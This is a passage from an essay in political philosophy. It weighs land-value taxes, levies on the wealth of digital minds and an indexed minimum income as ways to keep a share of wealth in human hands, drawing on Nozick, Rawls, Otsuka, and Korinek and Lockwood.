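A land-value tax would be harder to avoid. Owners can't move land abroad, and leaving a site empty doesn't reduce the tax, because it is based on what the site is worth without buildings or other improvements. Korinek and Lockwood explain that such a tax doesn't discourage production, because nobody produces land. They suggest taxing radio frequencies and orbital slots for satellites in the same way. But it is hard to tell which resources are really fixed in supply. A heavy tax on rare earth deposits, for example, could discourage companies from looking for new ones.

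Suppose digital minds hold a fifth of their wealth in land, valued as if there were no tax, and the state takes the whole rent of 4 per cent. The levy would equal 0.8 per cent of all their wealth. By the formula above, it could hold the human share at about 13 per cent (0.8/6) if humans saved the proceeds, but not at one half. Digital minds that lived in orbit and owned no land would pay nothing.

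If the state divided the rent from all land equally among humans, each of them could afford to rent an average plot however expensive land became. The dividend would work like the indexed minimum, but nobody would have to calculate an index. The man with the $4.5 billion plot would owe $180 million a year. If his plot were of average value, he would get the same amount back and could stay. If it were worth twice the average, he would have to find another $90 million a year. Digital minds with an equal claim would dilute the dividend, as they diluted left-libertarian shares of natural resources.

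### How much would the state have to interfere?

Nozick's main objection to patterns, apart from the rights they violate, is that free people constantly upset them. To preserve a pattern, the state must either keep stopping people from using their property as they wish or keep taking back what others have chosen to give. The levy's rate measures how much interference this requires. It is proportional to g, which is how much faster digital minds' wealth grows than human wealth when everyone saves and trades freely. If humans chose to save more and g fell from 6 percentage points to 2, keeping half of all wealth in human hands would take a levy of 1 per cent a year instead of 3.

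A digital mind that pays a levy of 3 per cent a year for 77 years ends up with about a tenth of what it would otherwise have had. It ends up with 63 per cent if the levy is 0.6 per cent, the rate for a 10 per cent human share, and 94 per cent if it pays only the 0.08 per cent that covers rent under the indexed minimum.

The digital performer in the earlier example charges each spectator 25 cents. If humans own exactly the share of property that the law protects, every ticket they buy takes them below it. To restore the share, the state must take 25 cents from digital minds and return it to humans. The money needn't all come from the performer, but digital minds as a group gain nothing from the sale. If the law instead guarantees a minimum income, the state acts only if paying for the ticket leaves the spectator below the minimum.

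A minimum also requires less information than a fixed share. To enforce a fixed share, officials would need to value everything that humans and digital minds own, including private businesses, and adjust the levy as the growth rates changed. With a minimum, they would need to know who has too little and raise enough to make up the difference. Indexing the minimum adds only the task of tracking a few prices, or no extra task if a land-value tax pays for it.

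Rawls denies that even the difference principle requires constant interference. As Otsuka notes, he thinks it would intrude on people's plans no more than familiar kinds of taxation do. A digital mind that knows it will owe 3 per cent a year can plan for that before it works or invests, and no official needs to inspect each sale.

This seems a good answer to the complaint that patterns require officials to interfere in every transaction, and it is even more convincing for a minimum income than for a fixed share. But Nozick also objects to taxation itself, so he would reject a levy of 0.08 per cent as well as one of 3 per cent.
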